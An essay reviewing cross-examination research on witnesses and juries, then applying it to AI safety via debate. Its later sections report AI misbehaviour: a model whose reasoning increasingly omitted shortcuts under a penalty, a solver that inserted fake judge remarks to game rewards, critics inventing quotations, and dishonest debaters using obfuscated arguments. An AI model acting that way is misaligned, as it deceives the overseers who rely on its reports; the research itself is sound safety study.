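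Psychologists study cross-examination by staging an event, so that they know what each witness saw. If all the witnesses are honest, the experiment can measure only how much questioning damages their testimony. Researchers must have some witnesses lie to test whether questioning also catches liars, and they need other people to watch and judge the witnesses to test whether a jury would notice.

### Honest children

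In an experiment published in 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the visit and answer four yes-or-no questions about it. Eight months after that, the children watched a recording of their own interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. The script came largely from court transcripts. The interviewer asked leading, complicated and even nonsensical questions, then gave the child a reason to back down: "I don't think that you did get to try on handcuffs."

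Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake. By the end, their answers were about as accurate as guesses, even among children who had got everything right the first time.

In a repeat of the experiment, nine- and ten-year-olds changed fewer answers and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

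The children apparently still remembered what had happened on the visit but gave way under pressure. In a later experiment, children who faced cross-examination within three days of their first interview did as badly as those who waited eight months. A week after the cross-examination, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level.

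That recovery is encouraging for redirect examination, which provides much of the benefit in Fluet and Lanzi's model. However, Zajac and colleagues have read trial transcripts in which nobody questioned the child again, even after the child had taken back an allegation. They also point out that the cross-examiner was absent from the final interview but would still be present in court.

Answering the same questions twice can also make children less accurate, so a fair test needs a comparison group. Fogliati and Bussey (2014), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events*, had 120 children aged about six or eight watch an adult do something wrong. Children questioned twice in the ordinary way were equally accurate both times. Those who were cross-examined the second time became less accurate about innocent details, and fewer of the older ones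 truthfully reported the wrongdoing.

### Honest adults

Adults resist cross-examination better, but not completely. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them, knowing that changes to their accounts on four points would help an imaginary client. Of the students, 73% changed their answer on at least one point and 14% on three, but none on all four. The students' accuracy fell by about a quarter.

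Half of the experiment concerned a different source of error. Some students had discussed the video with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. These students' first accounts were less accurate than those of students who had watched alone, but after cross-examination the two groups were equally accurate. The questioning had therefore removed a real difference in reliability that a test of witnesses should expose. With only 22 students, though, a moderate difference could easily have remained undetected.

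The style of a question affects how accurately people answer it. In an online experiment, 151 adults saw pictures of a woman stealing from a university department and answered 20 questions about them. A few days later, they answered again, with some of the questions reworded in styles that lawyers use. Questions containing "not" once or twice made them less accurate, though in a second experiment only questions with a single "not" clearly did. Leading questions made no clear difference in the first experiment and seemed to help in the second, possibly because adults who notice a lawyer pushing them towards an answer become suspicious of it. Questions with two negatives took almost twice as long to answer as simple ones, so some of the mistakes probably came from confusion about what "yes" would mean.

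The 151 adults changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. If questioning always had this effect, a changed answer would be some evidence that the original was wrong. But the share of correct answers fell from about 77% to about 65%, because the adults had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Cross-examination can therefore change a larger share of wrong answers than right ones and still make testimony less accurate overall.

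### Witnesses whom someone has told to lie

None of those witnesses was trying to deceive anyone. Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, tested lying directly. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents, working with the researchers, coached their children to say falsely that two activities had taken place. The other children did both activities. The researchers kept the 56 children who told the first interviewer that both had happened, so the liars and the honest children started with the same account.

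When the interviewer then asked neutral questions, both the liars and the honest children tended to stick to their stories. Under cross-examination, many liars moved towards the truth, but the honest children moved away from it by a similar amount. A listener could not have told the two groups apart by their answers.

Suppose cross-examination makes 40% of liars and 40% of honest witnesses reverse their accounts. If 20 of 100 witnesses are lying, 8 of them will switch to the truth, but 32 honest witnesses will switch to a falsehood, so the number of false accounts will rise from 20 to 44. If 80 are lying, the number will fall from 80 to 56. People who judge cross-examination by how many liars confess will therefore think it works best in courts where most witnesses lie.

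Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, also found that cross-examination had both benefits and harms. Their 149 children, aged about six or nine, took part in a staged event. The researchers coached some to accuse an adult of something they had not seen and others to deny something they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. In the second, cross-examination led more of them to tell the truth than repeating the ordinary questions did, but it also led uncoached children to retract true accusations.

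These results are partly consistent with Wigmore's optimism, since cross-examination uncovered lies that polite repetition did not. The harm to honest children may also be partly avoidable. The last experiment in Fogliati's doctoral thesis, *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports* (2014), tested an alternative form of cross-examination on 157 children aged eight to ten. It uncovered coached lies as well as the conventional form did, and it was better at preserving honest children's true reports. A court that adopted it would therefore detect lies just as well, at least among coached children of that age.

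### What people can tell by watching

A lying witness may give himself away to a jury even if he never changes his testimony. The natural baseline for judging whether cross-examination helps jurors notice is how well people spot lies without it. Greathouse (2009), in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?*, cites figures that the psychologist Aldert Vrij published in 2000, in which people correctly identified about 44% of liars and 64% of truthful speakers, so they disbelieved about 36% of the truthful ones. If half the speakers are lying, 54% of judgements are correct, which is the same figure that Ioannidis and colleagues give for judgements based on behaviour.

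People are bad at detecting lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. Many expect liars to avoid eye contact and fidget, but research has found that gaze is unrelated to lying and that liars tend to move their hands less. Observers also trust consistent stories, though consistency may not be a sign of honesty. Liars often repeat their first account almost word for word, whereas honest people add new details.

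Some psychologists have tried to make lying more tiring instead. Vrij and colleagues found that police trainees judged adults' honesty more accurately when the adults had to tell their stories in reverse order. Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, applied the idea to a mock courtroom. Children aged 9 to 12 testified about whether they had played a particular board game with a visitor a week before, and half of them were lying at her request. The cross-examiner asked for the story backwards, then asked unexpected questions, such as who had sat closest to the door, and finally asked for the story again in the normal order. He did not press the children to change their answers.

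Eighty-eight students each watched two honest and two lying children and judged whether each child was lying. They were right 49.4% of the time after direct examination and 52.3% of the time after cross-examination. They caught more of the lies after cross-examination but believed fewer of the true stories. Because half of the children were lying, these rates imply that the students disbelieved liars 1.2 percentage points less often than honest children before cross-examination and 4.6 points more often after it. The improvement amounts to about ten more correct judgements out of 352. Most of the children, honest or not, kept to their accounts throughout. The students found the older children's lies more credible than their true stories.

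In 1979, Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson compared two styles of cross-examination, although their unreliable witnesses were mistaken rather than dishonest. They staged a theft and asked witnesses to identify the thief from photographs. Some chose correctly, and others chose an innocent person. Greathouse reports that a questioner then cross-examined the witnesses with either leading or non-leading questions, and mock jurors decided whom to believe.

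| Witnesses and questioning | Liars or mistaken witnesses disbelieved | Honest or accurate witnesses disbelieved | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars and truth-tellers, no cross-examination (Vrij) | 44% | 36% | 8 |
| Eyewitnesses, non-leading questions (Wells and colleagues) | 14% | 24% | −10 |
| Eyewitnesses, leading questions (Wells and colleagues) | 27% | 16% | 11 |
| Children, direct examination (Saykaly) | – | – | −1 |
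| Children, reverse-order cross-examination (Saykaly) | – | – | 5 |

*The differences for Saykaly's children follow from the overall accuracy figures.*

Leading questions helped the jurors in the 1979 experiment. With non-leading questions, they disbelieved accurate witnesses more often than mistaken ones. This is compatible with the studies of children, in which leading questions did much of the harm, because a leading question can push a weak witness into error but can also make a confident witness's mistake less convincing.

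Even the best row in the table describes a weak test. Jurors were about 1.7 times as likely to disbelieve a mistaken witness as an accurate one, slightly less than the 1.9 that Fluet and Lanzi predict for deceitful plaintiffs in their main example. If 20 of 100 eyewitnesses were mistaken, jurors with these rates would disbelieve about 5 of the mistaken witnesses and 13 of the accurate ones. They would make about 27 errors, compared with 20 if they believed everybody. Acting on their doubts would reduce errors only if more than 37% of the witnesses were mistaken.

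Jurors seem to allow for unfair questions, so an honest child's retraction need not produce a wrong verdict. Zajac and Hayne gave mock jurors a case in which a girl took back her accusation of abuse during cross-examination. The conviction rate fell if the questions had suited her age, but did not fall significantly if they had not. In 46 real trials for child sexual abuse, convictions tended to follow the more complicated cross-examinations, perhaps because lawyers with weak cases use confusing questions, or because jurors respect a child who withstands them. Turtle and Wells found in 1988 that cross-examination helped mock jurors work out what witnesses had seen more than direct examination did, although the witnesses answered less accurately under cross-examination.

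### A mock trial with lying witnesses

Greathouse's doctoral experiment combined the event, the lie, the questioning and the jury. Each of 106 students went on a scavenger hunt with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner either pocketed a wallet or put it back while the student watched. The experimenter then announced that the wallet was missing and that the partner faced a charge of theft. She told each student either to testify truthfully or to lie, so some of the liars denied a theft they had seen and others accused an innocent man. Witnesses who convinced at least three of their four jurors would enter a raffle for $100 prizes.

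A research assistant playing the lawyer prepared each witness for about ten minutes and conducted the direct examination. A second assistant then cross-examined two-thirds of the witnesses. His one damaging fact was that a security camera had filmed the witness beside the defendant, close to the bag that held the wallet. In the traditional version, he opened with the footage, following the advice in trial manuals to begin with a strong attack. In the other version, he first asked where everyone had been standing and kept the footage for the end.

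The idea of disclosing evidence late came from research on police interviews, where psychologists call it the strategic use of evidence. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, people fetched a videotape from under a briefcase in a shop, and some also stole a wallet from the briefcase. If the interviewer began by mentioning fingerprints on the briefcase, the thieves worked an innocent explanation into their stories. If the interviewer let them talk first, they were more likely to contradict the evidence, and people watching were significantly better at spotting the lies.

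Liars in the mock trial were also more uncomfortable during cross-examination when the footage was held back. They averaged 5.7 on a nine-point scale of discomfort, compared with 3.9 for liars who heard about the footage at once. The timing made no significant difference to honest witnesses. Only 15% of liars offered an explanation for the footage when it came last, compared with 36% when it came first. But few honest witnesses explained it either, with 20% doing so when it came last and 25% when it came first. A juror who took silence about the footage as a sign of lying would have misjudged most honest witnesses.

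The researcher edited the testimony into half-hour videos of a theft trial and showed them to 419 adults eligible for jury service. The jurors rated liars and honest witnesses about equally honest, and neither form of cross-examination significantly changed this. They rated witnesses who faced the footage last as less consistent than those who faced it first, but did not treat the inconsistency as a sign of lying. They rated testimony for the defence as more truthful than testimony for the prosecution, perhaps because a stranger has little reason to lie for a defendant, while someone standing next to the wallet might accuse another person to protect himself.

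The dissertation reports average ratings rather than the share of witnesses whom jurors disbelieved, so it doesn't provide a true-positive or false-positive rate. It also doesn't prove that cross-examination is useless, because it could have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one. The 106 witnesses were divided among 12 combinations of conditions, about nine in each, and the same assistant cross-examined all of them.

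The assistant who prepared the witnesses did not know which of them were honest, but he could sometimes tell who was lying. On a nine-point scale of deceptiveness, he rated witnesses who falsely accused the defendant at 6.0 and those who truthfully accused him at 3.0. He could not tell the difference among witnesses who cleared the defendant, and the cross-examiner could not tell in either case. The assistant had talked to the witnesses before they rehearsed their answers. If real lawyers gain the same advantage, the lawyer who prepares a witness is best placed to notice a lie, but also wants the jury to believe the testimony.

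### Why the hidden evidence did not help jurors

The wallet thieves in the shop had a strong reason to deny touching the briefcase, and the fingerprints contradicted them if they denied it. In the mock trial, all the witnesses had stood next to the wallet, and they could admit this without changing their story. The footage did not show whether the defendant had taken anything, so the cross-examiner could use it to embarrass a witness but not to disprove the lie. This may be why jurors gained nothing from it.

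The order of questioning also differed. Hartwig's suspects gave a free account without knowing what evidence the interviewer had. In the mock trial, Greathouse reserved open questions for direct examination, for which a friendly lawyer had helped the witness prepare. The cross-examiner then asked only short, closed questions, as the manuals recommend. A liar who answers "yes" or "no" supplies few details to check.

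A cross-examiner would make the best use of a taxi receipt in the cartel case by first asking the employee how he spent the evening, and producing the receipt only after he had denied going near the hotel. If he had been there innocently, he would have had less reason to deny it. This works only if he does not already know about the receipt.

### Cross-examined experts

Expert witnesses raise a different difficulty, because jurors may not understand the evidence well enough to judge the answers. Kassin, Williams and Saunders tested how far a cross-examiner can exploit this in a 1990 experiment. Mock jurors read a rape trial in which the lawyer opened with an insinuating question, such as asking an expert whether it was true that colleagues thought poorly of her work. Greathouse reports that the question damaged the expert's credibility whether she admitted the claim, denied it or never answered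 because the other lawyer objected. Similar questions did not reduce the credibility of the woman who said she had been raped.

An insinuation that works even when the witness denies it will work equally well against good and bad experts. Research by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert did not find a form of cross-examination that helped jurors tell whether testimony was based on valid science.

Jurors may do better when they can compare two experts. In *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (Fahs-Beck Fund, 2021), 55 college students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality expert and one low-quality one. Half heard both experts cross-examined, and half heard no cross-examination. Cross-examination affected the students' judgements by helping them recognise the weaker expert's flaws, which changed how they rated that expert. Their ratings of the better expert did not account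 for the effect.

Deliberating in juries also moved the students' views towards the better expert, especially among those who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. These students shifted more if they had not heard cross-examination, presumably because those who had heard it already knew what was wrong with the weaker expert. Cross-examination may therefore add less in a real jury room than for a juror who decides alone. With so few students, the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It also concerns the quality of an expert's work rather than the expert's honesty, and a dishonest expert may do excellent work and then misreport it.

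### Whether real lawyers would do better

Defenders of cross-examination can object that these experiments leave out most of what makes it effective. A trial lawyer may spend weeks with the case file, so she knows what the witness told the police and wrote in his emails, and she can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds odd. Greathouse's cross-examiner read from a script, and the interviewer at the children's school had no evidence and attacked true and false answers alike.

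Part of this objection concerns lawyers' skill, and the evidence on skill does not favour the defenders of cross-examination. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor answered an early version of the objection in 1989 by having both inexperienced and experienced lawyers question accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses. Jurors' views of the defendant's guilt did not depend on whether the eyewitness was accurate, and the lawyers' experience made no difference. In a small study by Crossman and colleagues, experienced trial lawyers cross-examined 12 young children without a script, after an earlier interviewer had planted false beliefs in some of them. Many of the misled children became accurate, as Wigmore would have expected, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

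The questioning styles in the experiments are also realistic. According to Zajac and colleagues, legal textbooks warn against open questions in cross-examination and encourage lawyers to jump between topics. A well-prepared lawyer, like the interviewer at the school, wants the witness to back down whether or not he is right.

The objection is much stronger for documents. Hartwig's fingerprint study shows that evidence can separate liars from honest people if it contradicts a story that only a liar would tell. None of the studies of children gave the questioner such evidence, so they are weak evidence about a cartel trial with hotel bills and phone records. They are a better guide to cases that rest on one person's word against another's, as trials for child sexual abuse often do. In those cases the cross-examiner has to rely on pressure, and in the experiments pressure led honest and lying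 children alike to change their answers.

Preparation helps witnesses too. The students in the mock trial had ten minutes with a lawyer, and many, honest or not, said they had no strategy for cross-examination because they did not know what to expect. A real witness may have rehearsed for days. The stakes in the mock trial were also low. Some research suggests that liars are easier to detect when they have more to lose, but honest witnesses may then look just as nervous.

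The experimenters also decided who would lie, so they could not measure the deterrent effect that Posner thinks critics overlook. If he is right, the liars who testify in real trials will be more skilful than these students and children, and harder for a jury to recognise.

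## Whether the courtroom record carries over to judges of AI debates

Like jurors, the people who train AI systems may be given answers they cannot check. If they reward answers that look right, a system may learn to give false ones that look right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting a second AI system against the first. In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who knows less than they do. The system the judge picks as the winner earns a reward, and training makes the winning behavior more common.

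The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a 1,024-page ledger that the judge has no time to add up. The dishonest debater has to give a total for each half. The honest one has the right figures and points to the half that is wrong, then to the wrong quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge only has to add up one page. Irving and colleagues showed that with ideal debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Their only experiment used simple images of handwritten digits. They also warned that training could be unsafe even if it would end in honest debaters.

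### Questioning an earlier copy

In 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles in which one person honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges who did not know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-text debates missed this target even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject.

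The team then made the debaters settle one narrow claim at a time, and the dishonest ones turned to ambiguous wording. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with its bubble. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased. The debater could say he had meant the ice alone if his opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice with its bubble if she attacked the claim about overflowing.

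Barnes and colleagues addressed this ambiguity with a form of cross-examination that courts can't use. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the argument and so can't tell which meaning will be convenient later. If the copy says that "displacement" covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the overflowing tub. If it says the term includes the air, she attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it answers inconsistently, she shows the judge the contradiction. If it refuses to commit to a meaning, she can quote the refusal, and the dishonest debater should then be unable to rely on the claim.

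The nearest thing in a lawsuit to questioning an earlier copy of a debater is a deposition, which commits a witness to a story before he has heard the rest of the evidence. But at the deposition, the lawyer has to guess which details will matter at trial. If she had a copy of an employee from that morning, she could wait until he mentioned a trade fair on redirect, then ask the copy whether he and his boss had travelled anywhere together the week before.

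Copies also let a debater ask the same question repeatedly. The rules allow about ten tries, and the debater can show the judge whichever answer she likes. If a dishonest debater's copies answer "ice only" 80% of the time and "ice and air" the rest, ten tries have an 89% chance of producing both answers. But a dishonest debater can use the rule too. If an honest debater's copies slip up 5% of the time, ten tries have a 40% chance of producing at least one slip. A judge who saw only that answer would be misled, so the honest debater would need something like redirect examination to show the other answers.

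In theory, questioning copies of debaters extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but did not report how often judges chose correctly. They could not copy their human debaters, so they suggested substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, a teammate leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only what had happened up to the disputed statement. If the other team can tell which answer came from the teammate, it wins.

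### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that cross-examination does not block an evasion they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds an argument so long that neither side knows where the mistake is, although both know the conclusion is wrong.

In the ledger example, suppose the honest debater knows the total is wrong only because it does not match the bank balance. She has no figures for the two halves, so at each split she has to guess which half contains the mistake. If one page is wrong, she will reach it only once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge adds up a page, finds it correct and sides with the liar. If 100 pages were wrong, she would find one of them about a tenth of the time. Debate is therefore safer for arguments that would still hold despite a few mistakes than for ones that a single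 mistake would ruin.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from mathematics. A quick test can show that a huge number is the product of smaller ones without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater denies that the number has any prime factors and splits his claim into two parts, that there are none below some figure and that there are none above it. His opponent knows that one part is false, but she can't say which without finding the factors, which can be extremely hard.

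Questioning copies of a debater does not help when the debater doesn't know which step of the argument is false, because the copies can all defend each step consistently. A sincerely mistaken eyewitness is hard to cross-examine for a similar reason, although the eyewitness believes his conclusion and the debater does not.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Either debater can claim that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. The outcome then depends on something like the burden of proof. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, which favours obfuscation. Under the opposite rule, many true answers would lose.

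Obfuscated arguments aren't hard to make. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for all the physics puzzles they were studying. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate intended to reduce the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that debate had made a system safe, but that argument still depends on the assumption that obfuscated arguments don't succeed.

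### Court and debate compared

| | A trial | Training by debate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A rare prosecution, with limits on fines and prison terms | A lower reward whenever the judge rejects the answer |
| Exposure | A lawyer questions one witness, who remembers what he has said | An opponent can question many copies that have not seen the later argument |
| False positives | Nobody knows how many honest witnesses fail | Researchers can count them on problems with known answers |
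| Redirect | The witness's own lawyer asks further questions | The debater rebuts the criticism, if the rules allow it |
| Outside evidence | Hotel bills, phone records, other witnesses | Source texts, calculations and computer tests, where any exist |

An AI debater may also have more information than a cross-examining lawyer. The plaintiff's lawyer wasn't at the cartel meeting, but two copies of the same model have the same knowledge, so the honest copy can often predict what the other is hiding.

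The debaters' similarity is also a weakness, because copies of a model share mistakes. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to accept any claim on which the debaters agree. That was a good rule for Boudreau and McCubbins's students, whose experts had seen the right answer, but two copies of a model may agree on a false claim because they make the same mistake. Suppose each debater is wrong about 10% of claims. Both will be wrong about 1% of claims if their mistakes are unrelated, but if their mistakes are identical, both will be wrong about the full 10% and neither will object to the other's errors.

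Researchers can test debaters on problems with known answers to measure the true-positive and false-positive rates that courts have to guess at. They could then tell the judge how often honest debaters fail, as Fluet and Lanzi's model requires. But a judge model that stays fixed during training can't adjust by itself when the debaters find a new weakness in it. The rates may also differ for the questions debate is meant for, since nobody knows the answers to those.

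### Penalties in every round

A prosecutor has to prove what a witness believed, but a trainer can lower the reward for any answer the judge finds false. This penalty is closer to Cooter and Emons's truth bonds than to perjury law. Because the trainer can penalise every exposed lie immediately, the probability of a sanction can equal the probability of exposure. The penalty also need not be limited by wealth or lifespan, as it is for a human witness.

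Here is an invented example. A lie that escapes notice earns a model 1 point, an honest answer earns nothing, and debate exposes 10% of lies. If the penalty is *P*, lying earns 0.9 − 0.1*P* on average, so it stops paying when *P* reaches 9. Now suppose the judge also wrongly penalises 5% of honest answers. Honesty then costs 0.05*P* on average, and the penalty has to satisfy

0.9 − 0.1*P* ≤ −0.05*P*,

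which means it must be at least 18. If the judge penalised 10% of honest answers, honest and dishonest answers would be equally likely to suffer, and no penalty would work. In general, with exposure probability *d* and false-positive rate α, the penalty must be at least (1 − *d*)/(*d* − α).

| Lies exposed | No honest answers penalised | 5% penalised | 10% penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | no penalty works |
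| 30% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

*Smallest penalty that makes lying unprofitable, if an undetected lie earns 1 point*

With a penalty of 18, the model loses an average of 0.9 points for each honest answer. If it can say "I don't know" without losing points, training will push it to say that even when it does know. To prevent this, the trainer could award about 0.95 points for every answer that passes. Courts have the same problem when honest witnesses pretend to be unsure or avoid testifying.

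A severe penalty cannot fully make up for rare exposure in training either. Training reinforces the sampled answers that received more reward, so a penalty has no effect until a sampled lie is exposed. If debate exposed one lie in 1,000, a penalty 999 times the reward for an unexposed lie would be enough on average. But about 90% of batches of 100 lies would contain no exposed lie, and each of those batches would reinforce lying. Exposing lies more often would make training more consistent, much as small, certain penalties worked well on students in laboratory experiments.

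The trainer also rewards every lie that the judge misses. A witness who gets away with a lie may or may not lie again, but training turns the successful lie into a habit. A small training run at Google shows how a penalty can push misconduct out of sight. Google released the results alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but the run was not part of any released model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally took that reasoning into account.

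Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

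In this case, which was not a debate, the penalty partly punished what amounted to a confession. Federal perjury law tries to avoid that mistake by protecting witnesses who promptly correct false testimony. A debate judge could make the same mistake. If debaters always lose reward for conceding a weak point, but lose it for concealing one only when someone notices, training will favour concealment.

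### How often the judges were right

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues unopposed for one answer. Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that, under the same condition, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried problems in which the debaters had no hidden information, and found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

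In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The courtroom experiments suggest something similar, since evidence worked better than pressure in them.

These debaters had not trained against each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train a model to debate copies of itself, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and judges became more accurate. Earlier attempts at training debaters had not achieved this.

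*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. Some judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Other judges questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate, and the adviser argued for the wrong statement half of the time. The table also includes AI models as judges.

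| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8%† |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0%† |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9%† |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0%† |
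| Claude Sonnet 4 | Questioning one adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

*† marks changes that could be due to chance.*

The improvement among people is less impressive than it looks, because they started below 50% and even tossing a coin would have improved their score. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. A larger pool, which adds people who read debates before discussing them in groups, gives stronger evidence. In that pool, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right. When people were at least 85% confident, 75% of their answers were right, but they were that confident in only about a quarter of their answers.

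People who questioned a lone adviser did no better than guessing. This result is relevant to the old dispute about judges who do their own questioning, though such judges usually have other evidence too. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from letting an AI judge ask questions between rounds.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Discussion added nothing to what people had learned from the debate, and requiring panels of three AI judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. The researchers had told the judges beforehand what to believe about each topic, so the exact rates mean little, but the contrast suggests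 that a jury of copies is a poor safeguard against shared mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues explain some of the mixed results for AI judges. They had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. In three of the five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges, adding the critic raised a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the effect cross-examination is supposed to have.

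In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. These critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. A supervisor could look for both problems before relying on a debate, at least where the right answers are known, but five pairings are too few to show that these problems determine whether a critic helps.

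### Training against an opponent

Posner's argument that cross-examination deters lies is hard to test in court, because nobody sees the lies it prevents. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) could compare behavior with and without an opponent by training the same model both ways. The model solved hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for evaluation.

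Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that seemed to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver did not develop those tricks in this version, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

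The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak than about the two-point gain. A trainer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop, so a method that gets worse with more training is dangerous. Some of this stability may reflect slower learning, since the debate runs changed the model in smaller steps and only half of their training was on solving problems. But slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

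Critics told to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws ended up attacking and nitpicking just like critics told to make the strongest case they could. Unenforced oaths made some people more honest in the laboratory, but here the reward completely overrode the instruction to be honest. It also overrode instructions to behave badly, as solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore this and solve the problems.

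Critics also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Fluet and Lanzi's reasoning would predict this for a judge who does not know how often honest witnesses stumble. Limits of up to 150 words kept the critic from dominating, but sometimes left it too little room to explain a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that their solver became more accurate even as its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

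When the judge was weaker, because it could not reason before answering and was limited to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed it, much as insinuating questions about experts swayed mock jurors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

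The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. Their critics were not trained to win and could agree with a correct solution, so rebuttals probably had fewer misleading criticisms to correct. Redirect seems to matter most when the questioner is skilled and partisan and the judge is easily misled. Those conditions hold in many jury trials and could hold when people judge debates between much stronger systems.

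Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, even though a separate test showed that the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects for this, because a judge can check a doubtful step herself. A judge deciding whether a research plan is wise or a summary is fair may have nothing to check a persuasive argument against, like a jury that has to choose between one person's word and another's.
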